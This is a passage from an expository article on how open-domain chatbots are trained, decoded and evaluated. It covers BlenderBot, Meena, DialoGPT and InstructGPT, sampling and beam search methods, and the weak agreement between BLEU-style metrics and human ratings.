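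The gap was much larger when the workers wanted something. Shuster and colleagues had them choose from about 1,000 tasks and ask the bot for help over several turns:

| Model | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 24.8% |
| OPT-175B, instructions only | 31.0% |
| OPT-175B, instructions and worked examples | 43.0% |
| SeeKeR, a 3B chatbot fine-tuned to search the internet | 49.3% |
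| BlenderBot 3, 175B | 64.8% |

Once again a small fine-tuned model beat a far larger one without fine-tuning, and the best result needed both.

OpenAI meanwhile tuned general models directly for helpfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which has the same architecture as the general model GPT-3. People first wrote examples of good answers. Then they compared the model's own outputs, and training rewarded the model for producing the kind they preferred. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not require conversations between equals for the model to imitate. Shuster and colleagues compared InstructGPT with BlenderBot 3 on questions about recent news. BlenderBot 3, which could search the web, won 82% of the votes for being current and 76% for being specific. InstructGPT won 57% for being sensible,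 often by admitting that it had not heard of the topic. The two tied on being true and interesting.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained for conversation in much the same way. Its success led developers to pre-train models on general text, including forum conversations, and then teach them to converse. The leading systems no longer use chat-only pre-training, the method of Meena and BlenderBot. The versions of DialoGPT that started from GPT-2 were an early, small example of building a chatbot on a general model, although their second stage of training still used Reddit comments.

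Part of the reason is that people now want something different from these programs. Shuster and colleagues point out that a developer can train a bot to imitate the human side of a conversation when both speakers play similar roles. This breaks down once people treat the bot as an assistant, because they don't want the bot to treat them as an assistant in return. Forum threads are full of people talking as equals, and hardly any commenter behaves like a patient assistant.

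### What tuning takes away

Developers now use "post-training" to mean all training after pre-training. This includes training on instruction-following, human preferences and, more recently, step-by-step reasoning. Post-training makes models more useful, but there is growing evidence that it also makes them less like people.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured the probability a model gave to what each person did, which is the same idea as perplexity. In one experiment, people pressed a key to show whether a word such as "airport" exists in English, and one participant indicated that "seaplane" does not. A model that imitates people well must give such mistakes some probability.

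In almost every comparison, the pre-trained model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did. The gap was small but grew across generations of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues largely rule out the explanation that post-trained models are just more confident in their first choice. Such models would still pick people's most common response as often as before, and the post-trained models did not. The gap was among the largest in experiments on language, the part of the data closest to chat.

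Whether fine-tuning causes this loss depends on what the tuning rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of the same psychology data. It predicted people's behavior better than it had before fine-tuning, even in experiments it had not trained on.

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) tuned existing assistants to sound more human in conversation. They started from 557 games of a Turing test in which a judge talked to both a person and a program. They used GPT-5 to list what set the two apart, reduced the list to 16 traits, and fitted weights to them. Keeping replies brief and casual without over-explaining counted most towards seeming human, followed by small typos and uneven punctuation. Some human-sounding traits, such as idiomatic phrasing and playful humor, counted against a speaker, perhaps because programs trying to pass as people overdo them.

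Hasan and colleagues then generated conversations, scored them on these traits, and trained models to favor the higher-scoring one in each of 7,175 pairs. In a test, 69 people played doctors talking to two simulated patients at a time and judged which seemed more human. Counting partial preferences, the retrained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, the ordinary version 53.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. The gap between the two Qwen versions is modest for little more than 200 comparisons per model. When asked what had guided them, 22 of 55 participants mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned recognizable signs of AI such as the long dash, and 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality. Hasan and colleagues trained seven models this way, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and found no clear relation between a model's size and how much more human its conversation became.

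## How a trained model chooses its reply

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and decoding uses those probabilities to produce a reply. Decoding can matter as much as training. The fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, which won 49% of the votes against conversations between two people, used a decoding rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens long. When Roller and colleagues removed that rule, its share fell to 21%, below the 36% won by the model without fine-tuning.

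### From scores to a token

At each position in the reply, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder converts the scores into probabilities and can then sample, which means drawing a token at random according to them. Before converting the scores, it can divide them by a number T, the temperature. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / ( exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … )

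If there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the top token is chosen more often. At 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adiwardana and colleagues found that a high temperature gave Meena's replies more rare words that fitted the context, such as names, but also more mistakes. A low temperature produced more articles and prepositions, which are safer but less specific.

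Temperature never removes a token completely. Most of the 8,000 tokens in Meena's vocabulary make no sense at any given point. Each has a tiny probability, but Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts their total at a few percent. If the total is 3%, a 20-token reply has a 46% chance of containing at least one of them, and the model then has to continue from the mistake.

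Top-k sampling cuts off this tail. The decoder keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next token from them. With k = 2, the third token in the example is dropped and the other two get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. DialoGPT's decoder used k = 10.

A fixed k works poorly at some positions. After "The capital of France is", nine of the ten tokens that DialoGPT's decoder keeps are probably wrong, while hundreds of words might fit at the start of a story. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. The set is small when one token is much more likely than the rest and large when many are plausible.

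### Searching for the most probable reply

A decoder can also skip the random draw and look for the most probable reply. The simplest way is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the most probable reply because a probable first token may have only improbable continuations. Suppose a user asks "What are you doing?" and the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "Not" 0.4. After "I'm", the most probable next token has a probability of 0.4, while after "Not", the word "much" has 0.9. Greedy search begins with "I'm" and reaches 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, but "Not much" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

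Beam search keeps several partial replies, and their number is the beam size. At each step it extends each of them with every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a beam size of 2, it would carry both "I'm" and "Not" forward and find "Not much". Each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1, which favors short replies, so many decoders adjust the score for length.

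*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018), a study of earlier neural chatbots, reports that people rated beam search well above greedy search. A refined beam search found even more probable replies, but people rated them hardly any higher.

Beam search can produce poor replies with a stronger model such as Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" and listed the top ten replies from beam search. Seven began "I don't like the ocean" and then declared love for it. The other three, including the top-ranked one, began "Why don't you like the ocean?", which doesn't answer the question. The same network gave much better replies when they sampled from it. In one, it mentioned snorkeling and a move to Hawaii to study marine biology. In another, it claimed to have been born in the desert and to have hardly ever seen flowing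 water.

Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to explain why the most probable text is so odd. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 tries, and an ordinary run contains about ten tails. Ordinary replies likewise contain a few mildly surprising words, so a reply with none is unlike what people write.

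### DialoGPT's backward model

To avoid bland replies, Zhang and colleagues generated 16 candidates by top-k sampling. A second model of the same size, trained to predict the previous message from a reply, then computed the probability of the user's actual message given each candidate. The decoder kept the candidate that made the user's message most probable.

This penalizes bland replies because "I don't know" could follow almost any message, so it gives the backward model little to go on. Bayes' rule shows the same thing in terms of the ordinary model:

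P(message | reply) = P(reply | message) × P(message) / P(reply)

The user's message is the same for all 16 candidates, so the ranking depends on how much more probable a reply is after this message than in general. Suppose the user asks how long the flight is. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after this question and 0.01 overall, its ratio is 2. If "Eight hours, with a stop in Dubai" has a probability of 0.0001 after the question and 0.0000001 overall, its ratio is 1,000, so it ranks higher. Researchers call this method maximum mutual information, after the measure of how much knowing one thing helps predict another.

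Zhang and colleagues also tried building this preference into the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies from which the backward model could easily predict the user's message. The model learned to repeat the user's message, because no other reply makes a message easier to predict than a copy of it. Ranking mostly avoids this because it can only choose among 16 replies that the ordinary model has produced, and few of those are copies. Zhang and colleagues note that older recurrent networks had not learned to copy in this way, and they suspect that the Transformer's greater capacity makes it more prone to do so.

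To test the ranking, judges compared pairs of replies from the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT model. The table shows their votes on which reply seemed more human, excluding ties, alongside BLEU-4 scores, which measure word overlap.

| Decoding | BLEU-4 | Average length in words | Votes against greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 4.56% | 12.2 | – |
| Beam search | 7.92% | 11.3 | 40% to 54% |
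| 16 samples, ranked by backward model | 3.94% | 17.2 | 54% to 41% |

The judges preferred the ranked replies to the greedy ones, although BLEU scored the greedy ones higher. They also favored the ranked replies on relevance and informativeness. These replies were 40% longer than the greedy ones, which may account for some of their appeal. Google had to test DialoGPT without ranking, so Meena beat a weaker version than the one these judges liked best.

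### Meena's sample-and-rank

Meena also generated several candidate replies, but it ranked them by the probability that the same model assigned to each. Adiwardana and colleagues call this method sample-and-rank. They sampled 20 replies independently at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable one.

Choosing the likeliest of 20 random draws rewards the same kind of probability that the backward model was meant to correct for, but it need not produce "I don't know", because that draw is usually still far from the likeliest reply of all. The ranking probably helps mainly by removing replies in which a bad draw has produced nonsense, since a single very improbable token sharply lowers the probability of the whole reply. Adiwardana and colleagues add that the model must have a low perplexity for this to work, since only then can the decoder sample at a high temperature and still get sensible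 candidates.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* reports the effect of ranking in points of SSA, the average of the percentage of replies that crowd workers rate sensible and the percentage they rate specific. Going from 1 sampled reply to 20 added about 10 points. By that estimate, Meena would have scored roughly 62% without ranking, not far above the 56% of the hand-written chatbot Mitsuku.

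Raising the number of samples from 20 to 400 made replies less sensible and hardly more specific. Adiwardana and colleagues don't explain this, but it fits the ocean example. As the decoder draws more replies, the one it selects gets closer to what beam search would find, and a reply can be probable and still make no sense, as "Why don't you like the ocean?" does.

Replacing the temperature of 0.88 with top-k sampling (k = 40, at a temperature of 1) raised SSA from 72% to 74%. This is a small gain, and repeated tests had a standard deviation of one or two points, but the gain appeared both on fixed contexts and in live conversations.

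### Stopping repetition

About a third of the live conversations with this basic version of Meena contained repeated turns towards the end. In one, a user asked about visiting India, Japan and Paris, and Meena answered the question about Japan with "I'd love to go to Japan too." Meena gave the same answer when the user asked whether it was lying, and almost the same answer to the next three messages, including a complaint that it was blocking the user out.

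Once a sentence is in the context, the model is more likely to produce it again, and each repetition raises that probability further. Choosing the most likely of 20 candidates probably makes these loops worse. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a rule that discards any candidate that shares a long sequence with an earlier turn. SSA in live conversations rose from 74% to 79%, but the final version also used the classifier that removed potentially toxic candidates, so some of the five points may have come from that.

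BlenderBot's decoder used a stricter rule that forbade any sequence of three tokens already in the reply or the context. In self-chat, judges preferred conversations with this blocking by 59% to 41%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance with about 140 votes.

Blocking works within a conversation, so it doesn't stop the bot from reusing a phrase across conversations. In 100 conversations with crowd workers, BlenderBot produced "Do you have" 110 times, while people wrote it 6 times in the same number of messages. Blocking also misses repeated ideas. If a user mentioned walking their dog, BlenderBot tended to claim that it had a dog and loved walking it too.

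### Is beam search really dull?

Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that beam search gives repetitive and uninteresting replies. Roller and colleagues thought the trouble was mostly length. Plain beam search produced replies averaging 9.5 tokens, about half the length of people's messages to each other. They therefore set the probability of the end marker to zero until the reply reached a minimum length, and had judges vote on several minimums in self-chat:

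| Minimum length in tokens | Votes for the minimum | Votes for no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 40 | 82% | 18% |
| Predicted for each reply (5 to 20) | 69% | 31% |
| Predicted for each reply (10 to 40) | 81% | 19% |

The last two rows show results with a classifier trained on real conversations to predict how long a person's next message would be. The classifier made the lengths more natural but the system more complicated, and it did no better than a fixed minimum length of 20, which Roller and colleagues adopted.

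With that minimum, the average reply in conversations with crowd workers was 21.3 tokens, so the decoder usually stopped almost as soon as the rule allowed. The rule probably works because stock replies such as "I don't know" take only a few tokens, so the model has to add something more detailed. People also wrote longer messages back, 16.3 tokens on average compared with 11.3. Judges may also have liked the length itself, since a longer reply can look like interest in the other person.

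Roller and colleagues then compared beam search, with a beam size of 10 and a minimum length of 20 tokens, to two sampling methods. Sample-and-rank won 52% of the votes against beam search, and top-k sampling won 50%. Beam search beat greedy search 55% to 45%, and a beam size of 10 beat one of 30 by 58% to 42%. None of these results was statistically significant.

The two teams' evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. Adiwardana and colleagues showed ten replies to a single question but no ratings of beam search. Roller and colleagues had ratings, but with so few votes they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the methods. Both teams found plain beam search dull. The fine-tuned BlenderBot only tied with Meena on which bot people would rather talk to, but it won 75% of the votes once its replies had a minimum length. The minimum length therefore removed much of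 the dullness, at least in a model fine-tuned on friendly conversation. Meena had no such fine-tuning, and outsiders could not test a minimum length on it because Google did not release the model.

In *EVA2.0*, Gu, Wen and colleagues (2022) compared seven decoding set-ups for a Chinese chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, and none was best on every measure. Volunteers found 60% of replies sensible with top-p sampling, 80% with greedy search plus repetition blocking, and 76% with the set-up they finally chose, which combined beam search, sampling, a length adjustment and repetition blocking. Adding a minimum length to that combination made the chatbot contradict itself more, lowering the share of consistent replies from 100% to 92%. The published percentages are all even, which suggests 50 replies per set-up. If so, the drop in consistency is four replies and greedy search's lead over the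 chosen set-up is two, so only the poor result for plain sampling looks reliable.

*Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) describes another mixture of beam search and sampling. The decoder kept six partial replies and extended each by sampling from the 50 most probable tokens. The developers wanted a middle way between short, uninformative replies and long, incoherent ones.

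### Decoding in 2026

Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have since largely abandoned beam search and that top-p sampling, usually combined with a temperature, is now the default. Developers still choose the values mostly by trial and error. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the choice of temperature as ad hoc experimentation for each application, and *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that developers typically fix the settings once for a whole model or dataset. New cut-off rules keep appearing, and the evidence for them can be weak. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* cites a 2025 critique by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that flaws in the evaluations had obscured how one popular rule, min-p, really behaves.

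Some companies now discourage or prevent developers from changing these settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, as in Meena's Japan example. Schmalbach reports in a blog post that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature, top-k or top-p value a developer sends. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, reports the same of Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

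Google says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature, so training and decoding are no longer separate choices for that model. Outside researchers also lose the kind of experiment that Roller and colleagues ran. They held a model fixed, changed only its decoder, and found that one rule about length gained more votes than fine-tuning did.

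## Comparing a reply with human reference replies

DialoGPT's beam-search replies scored far higher on BLEU than its greedy ones, although judges preferred the greedy ones. Researchers use scores like BLEU because, once they have human replies as references, they can test every small change to a model without paying judges. But a reply that resembles the reference may not be a good reply.

### How BLEU works

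IBM researchers developed BLEU for machine translation. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, recalls that they presented it in July 2001 as an "evaluation understudy", a stand-in for slow and expensive human judges. It measures how many of the word sequences in a machine's output also occur in the reference. For sequences of up to N words,

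BLEU-N = BP × exp( (1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

pₙ is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The exponential part is the geometric mean of these shares. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the reply is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the reply.

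*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives an example in which the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." and the model's reply is the same sentence with "No" in place of "Yes". Counting punctuation, each has 11 tokens, so p₁ is 10/11, p₂ is 9/10, p₃ is 8/9 and p₄ is 7/8. Their product is 7/11, and its fourth root is 0.893, so the reply gets a BLEU-4 of 89.3% even though it contradicts the reference. In a reply such as "Disney World", all the sequences occur in the reference, but the reply has only 2 tokens against 11, so a brevity penalty of exp(−4.5) reduces its BLEU-2 to 1.1%.

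The opposite error, a low score for a good reply, is more common in conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends making plans for the evening. One suggests a movie, and the reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a good answer, but none of its nine words is in the reference, so p₁ is 0 and so is BLEU.

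A more similar reference might not raise the score. If the friend had answered "Sure, is the new film out?", the model's reply would share five of its nine words with the reference but no two-word sequence, so BLEU-2 would still be zero. Researchers reduce this problem by adding up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. When they score single replies, they usually add a tiny constant, a technique called smoothing, so that having no matches at one sequence length does not make the whole score zero.

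### Looking beyond exact matches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology soon produced its own version of BLEU. NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) lists the main changes, including a gentler length penalty and extra weight for rarer sequences, so that matching "Disney World" raises the score more than matching "I don't". The NIST score can go above 1 and is not a percentage.

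METEOR matches words in the reply with words in the reference, and also accepts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word. It combines the share of the reply's words that are matched with the share of the reference's words that are matched. ROUGE-L, which comes from text summarization, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

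Embedding scores are designed to compare meanings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear nearby, so "film" and "movie" get similar lists. Embedding average takes the mean of the lists in each text and measures how closely the two means point in the same direction. Vector extrema replaces the mean with the most extreme value at each position in the lists, which gives distinctive words more influence. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

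None of this solves the movie example, because the reference reply declines the suggestion and the model's reply accepts it. Even a perfect measure of meaning would rate the two as very different.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Liu and colleagues tested all of these scores except NIST on two collections of real conversations. One consisted of casual exchanges on Twitter, and the other of chats in which people help each other with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They took 20 conversations from each and collected five replies to each conversation:

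- a random message from elsewhere in the data
- a reply written by a person
- a reply from a program that searches old conversations for distinctive words
- a reply that a neural network, the Dual Encoder, picked from old messages
- a new reply from a generative neural network called HRED

Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the 100 replies in each collection for appropriateness, on a scale of 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two measures rank the replies. Asterisks mark statistically significant results for the automatic scores.

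| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36* | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34* | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21* | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23* | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21* | 0.09 |
| One half of the judges against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

BLEU-2, the best score, accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how people ranked the Twitter replies. No score did significantly better than chance on Ubuntu. Liu and colleagues suggest that good Ubuntu answers contain technical words that their chatbots were unlikely to produce.

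The test should have been easy, since it included random messages as well as replies by people. It was also small, with 100 replies, so the true correlation for BLEU-2 on Twitter could plausibly be from about 0.17 to 0.52, and the Ubuntu test could have missed a real correlation of up to about 0.2. The judges' 0.95 is the agreement between the average ratings of two groups, and individual judges agreed only moderately.

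Part of BLEU's weak correlation with human ratings came from punctuation and very common words, which hardly affect meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 came almost entirely from smoothing. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so the order of the others depended on their shorter matches.

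Length mattered too. Liu and colleagues split the Twitter replies by whether their length was within about six words of the reference's:

| Score | Similar length (47 replies) | Different length (53 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.172 | 0.101 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| METEOR | 0.239 | 0.207 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 2.66 | 2.57 |

The three automatic scores fell significantly when the lengths differed, but the human ratings barely changed (p = 0.73). BLEU penalizes replies shorter than the reference through its brevity penalty, and longer ones because their extra words probably match nothing.

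The embedding scores made different mistakes. In one Twitter conversation, someone said that they had never felt sadder, and a chatbot's reply ended "i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" Judges rated the reply badly, but its embedding scores were high. Liu and colleagues think this was because the reply and the reference both used the word "i", and because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", which was in the reference.

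These scores can still make one chatbot look much better than another. On Ubuntu, HRED had an embedding average of 0.58 and a simpler generative network had 0.13, with margins of error of only 0.003. This gap does not show that HRED gave better replies, because the embedding average did not correlate with people's ratings on Ubuntu. The judges did not rate the simpler network, so its true ranking is unknown.

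### How DialoGPT outscored people

Researchers kept using these scores after Liu and colleagues' results, and three years later DialoGPT scored higher than people on some of them. The test came from a 2018 research competition, described in *Overview of the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge* (D'Haro, Yoshino and colleagues, 2020). The test had 2,208 Reddit contexts, each with at least six replies from commenters. The organizers used five of the replies as references and set one aside so that they could score a person's reply in the same way as a chatbot's. With several references, a word sequence counts as a match in BLEU if it occurs in any of them.

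| Source of replies | BLEU-4 | NIST-4 | METEOR | Two-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 1.83% | 2.52 | 8.1% | 32.5% |
| DialoGPT 345M, greedy search | 2.31% | 2.82 | 8.5% | 39.7% |
| DialoGPT 345M, beam search | 6.05% | 2.97 | 9.3% | 51.0% |
| People (the reply set aside) | 3.13% | 2.65 | 8.3% | 67.0% |
| Always "I don't know what you mean." | 2.87% | 0.18 | 7.5% | 0.1% |

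With beam search, DialoGPT scored almost twice as high on BLEU-4 as human replies did. Zhang and colleagues did not conclude that its replies were more realistic. They argue that training pushes the model towards the most likely reply, which is probably near the middle of all the replies people might give, while any one person's reply is further from the middle.

This would help if, for example, four people's replies were the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If three corners are the references and the fourth is the reply set aside, that reply is on average 1.14 away from the references. A reply at the center is 0.71 away from each reference, so it scores better than the person's reply even though nobody gave it.

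However, sentences don't have midpoints. When a caller reports a break-in, no reply lies halfway between "Was anything stolen?" and "I will send someone right away." At best, a likely reply is central in that it uses words that many replies use. Zhang and colleagues did not measure distances between replies, but if their argument is right, a decoder that finds more probable replies should get a higher BLEU. Beam search is such a decoder, and it raised BLEU-4 from 2.31% to 6.05%. Ranking samples with the backward model, which moves away from the most probable replies, lowered BLEU on Zhang and colleagues' own test set.

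The last row of the table points to a simpler cause. D'Haro and colleagues included a fake chatbot that always gave the same reply, which they had chosen because it did well on the automatic scores. Its BLEU-4 was higher than that of every team's main entry and close to that of people. One fixed sentence can hardly be in the middle of the possible replies to 2,208 different conversations. It scores well because it consists of very common word sequences, and one of the five references often contains "I don't know".

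NIST gives common sequences little weight, so the fixed answer's score fell to 0.18. DialoGPT's score did not fall like this, so stock phrases cannot explain its whole lead on this test. On Zhang and colleagues' own set of 6,000 Reddit contexts, DialoGPT with beam search had a much smaller lead on BLEU-4, 7.92% against 7.48% for people, and people were ahead on NIST-4, by 4.25 to 3.5. Zhang and colleagues' explanation therefore looks partly right, but the size of the effect depends on the score and the test set. Some commenters' replies are also jokes or memes, which share few words with anyone else's.

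Crowd workers rated ten sources of replies from the competition, including people and the fixed answer, for relevance and interest. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.54 for BLEU-4, 0.65 for METEOR and 0.67 for NIST-4, and an unweighted combination of the three reached 0.75. These correlations are much higher than Liu and colleagues' figures, partly because averaging over many replies cancels out errors on single ones. But there were only ten sources, and the result depends partly on the human entry, which came first on both the ratings and NIST-4. Recalculating from the published scores without it lowers NIST-4's correlation from 0.67 to about 0.54. D'Haro and colleagues recommend automatic scores for day-to-day development and human ratings for the final comparison.

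### Adding more references

If one reference cannot represent all the good replies to a remark, evaluators can collect more. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, asked crowd workers to write four more replies to each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. In a check on 100 contexts, other workers rated 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. The researchers then scored each chatbot reply against all five references and kept the highest score.

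In one context, a customer asks for the check and a chatbot replies "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". People rated this reply 5 out of 5. Its BLEU-2 is 2.8% against the original reference, which asks how everything was. BLEU-2 rises to 32.6% when new references are added, one of which is "i'll be right back with it".

Gupta and colleagues then collected ratings of 500 replies, from four chatbots and from people, and calculated Spearman correlations:

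| Score | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every score improved, but the best reached only 0.28. The scores rose steeply up to three to five references and had levelled off by about eight, so collecting more would not have closed the gap.

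The extra references also put people back above the chatbots. With one reference, people had a BLEU-2 of 5.1% and the best chatbot 6.6%. With five, people had 16.4% and the best chatbot 10.6%. But extra references do not always put people ahead, since DialoGPT scored higher than people even with five. DialoGPT was a much stronger model than those Gupta and colleagues tested. Their human score may also have been higher because one crowd worker wrote four replies to each context, and those replies could share the worker's habits of phrasing, whereas Reddit replies come from different people.

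D'Haro and colleagues instead recommend a single reference for BLEU, because one deflecting reply among several references is enough to reward a bot that always deflects. In their data, using a single reference put almost all the entries back above the fixed answer. Gupta and colleagues had no such bot in their test, though they note that extra references raise the scores of dull replies too. Both findings can be true, because more references help BLEU recognize a good reply but also give a stock phrase more chances to match. A score that gives common phrases less weight, such as NIST, avoids much of the conflict.

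Another approach is to have people rate the references. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies to similar messages, and crowd workers judged how well each one fitted the new context. The ratings became weights from −1 to +1. For example, "The weather in russia is very cool" got −0.7 as a reply to someone who said they could imagine how beautiful the snow was. A matching sequence gets the weight of the highest-rated reference that contains it, so matching only badly rated references lowers the score.

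For batches of 100 replies, ordinary BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.26 with one reference and 0.32 with all references weighted equally. Using the weights raised the correlation to 0.48, but the ratings behind them apply to only one test set, so every new set needs its own. Liu and colleagues considered this impractical in most cases and suggested training a model to score replies instead, which other researchers later did.

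Evaluators can also use the real reply without counting words. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) mixed it with four random messages and asked people and a neural network to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Who chose | Film dialogue | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | 66% | 74% | 53% |
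| Computer science students | 70% | 88% | 84% |
| Neural network | 51% | 67% | 66% |

The Ubuntu figure for crowd workers covers those who did not claim expertise, but the self-described experts did no better. This test is easy to score and has a clear human benchmark. But it measures whether a system can recognize the right reply, and a system that does this well may still write poor replies. People often fail the test too, partly because a random message is sometimes a reasonable answer.

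### Are these scores still in use?

Zhang and Traum write that many papers on open-domain and personalized chatbots still use BLEU, ROUGE and F1 (another measure of shared words) as main results. They re-examined LAPDOG, a 2023 system that adds retrieved stories to a chatbot's persona and whose training used the same scores. Two people and two language models rated replies from LAPDOG, a simpler system and the original human speakers in 20 dialogues. BLEU's average correlation with each judge's ratings was between 0.02 and 0.15, while pairs of judges correlated at 0.29 to 0.54. LAPDOG's published advantage over the simpler system also largely disappeared once Zhang and Traum restored parts of the conversations that its code had dropped. This is weak evidence by itself, because the study used only 20 dialogues and one judge was also an author, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' findings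 from ten years earlier.

Researchers also use these scores to evaluate today's language models. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compares models' answers to Reddit questions with summaries of human replies. Every model scored below 1% on BLEU-4. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 6.2% on BLEU-1.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, report a BLEU score of 21.7% for Mistral-7B on similar questions. The main difference is probably the references. They used people's actual replies, with a median of 14 per question, and kept the best match. A BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of its references.

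Krishnappa and colleagues also measured how much of the score a model can get without answering the question. They scored five models' answers to 11,528 questions from September 2025, comparing each answer with the replies to a different question. The average BLEU-1 was 16.6%, compared with 21.9% when the replies were to the right question, so any fluent answer could get about three quarters of the score.

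The five models differed by only 1.5 points of BLEU-1, and their order changed from one version of the score to another. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that scores that separate real answers from random ones well are poor at ranking models. BERTScore, a newer embedding score, seemed to be an exception, but most of the difference in its scores came from the length of the answers. The five models, all of similar size, may instead have been about equally good. Three larger language models that Krishnappa and colleagues used as judges also found little difference between them.

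## Human ratings of single replies

Microsoft and Google both paid crowd workers to judge DialoGPT's replies one at a time. Microsoft's workers rated them about as good as people's replies, but Google's rated them below those of the hand-written chatbot Mitsuku.

### DialoGPT against Reddit commenters

Zhang and colleagues also ran two comparisons between DialoGPT's replies and ones that Reddit commenters had posted. As in their comparisons of DialoGPT's sizes and decoders, three judges voted on a pair of replies to each of 2,000 Reddit contexts. Judges could also call a pair even, so the percentages below do not add up to 100.

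| Question | Plain DialoGPT against people | Re-ranked DialoGPT against people |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 45% to 47% | 48% to 43% |
| More informative | 45% to 51% | 50% to 46% |
| More likely to be human | 45% to 50% | 50% to 46% |

Both versions of DialoGPT had 345 million parameters. The version that used greedy search was rated close to the commenters. Raters preferred the version that ranked its samples with the backward model to the commenters on every question, including which reply sounded more human.

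Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the commenters' replies were erratic or depended on internet jokes that the judges did not know. One judge protested that "I was today years old when I realized this", a common forum joke about having just learned something, did not sound human. Length may also have helped the re-ranked replies, which averaged 17.2 words, compared with 13.1 for the commenters' replies.

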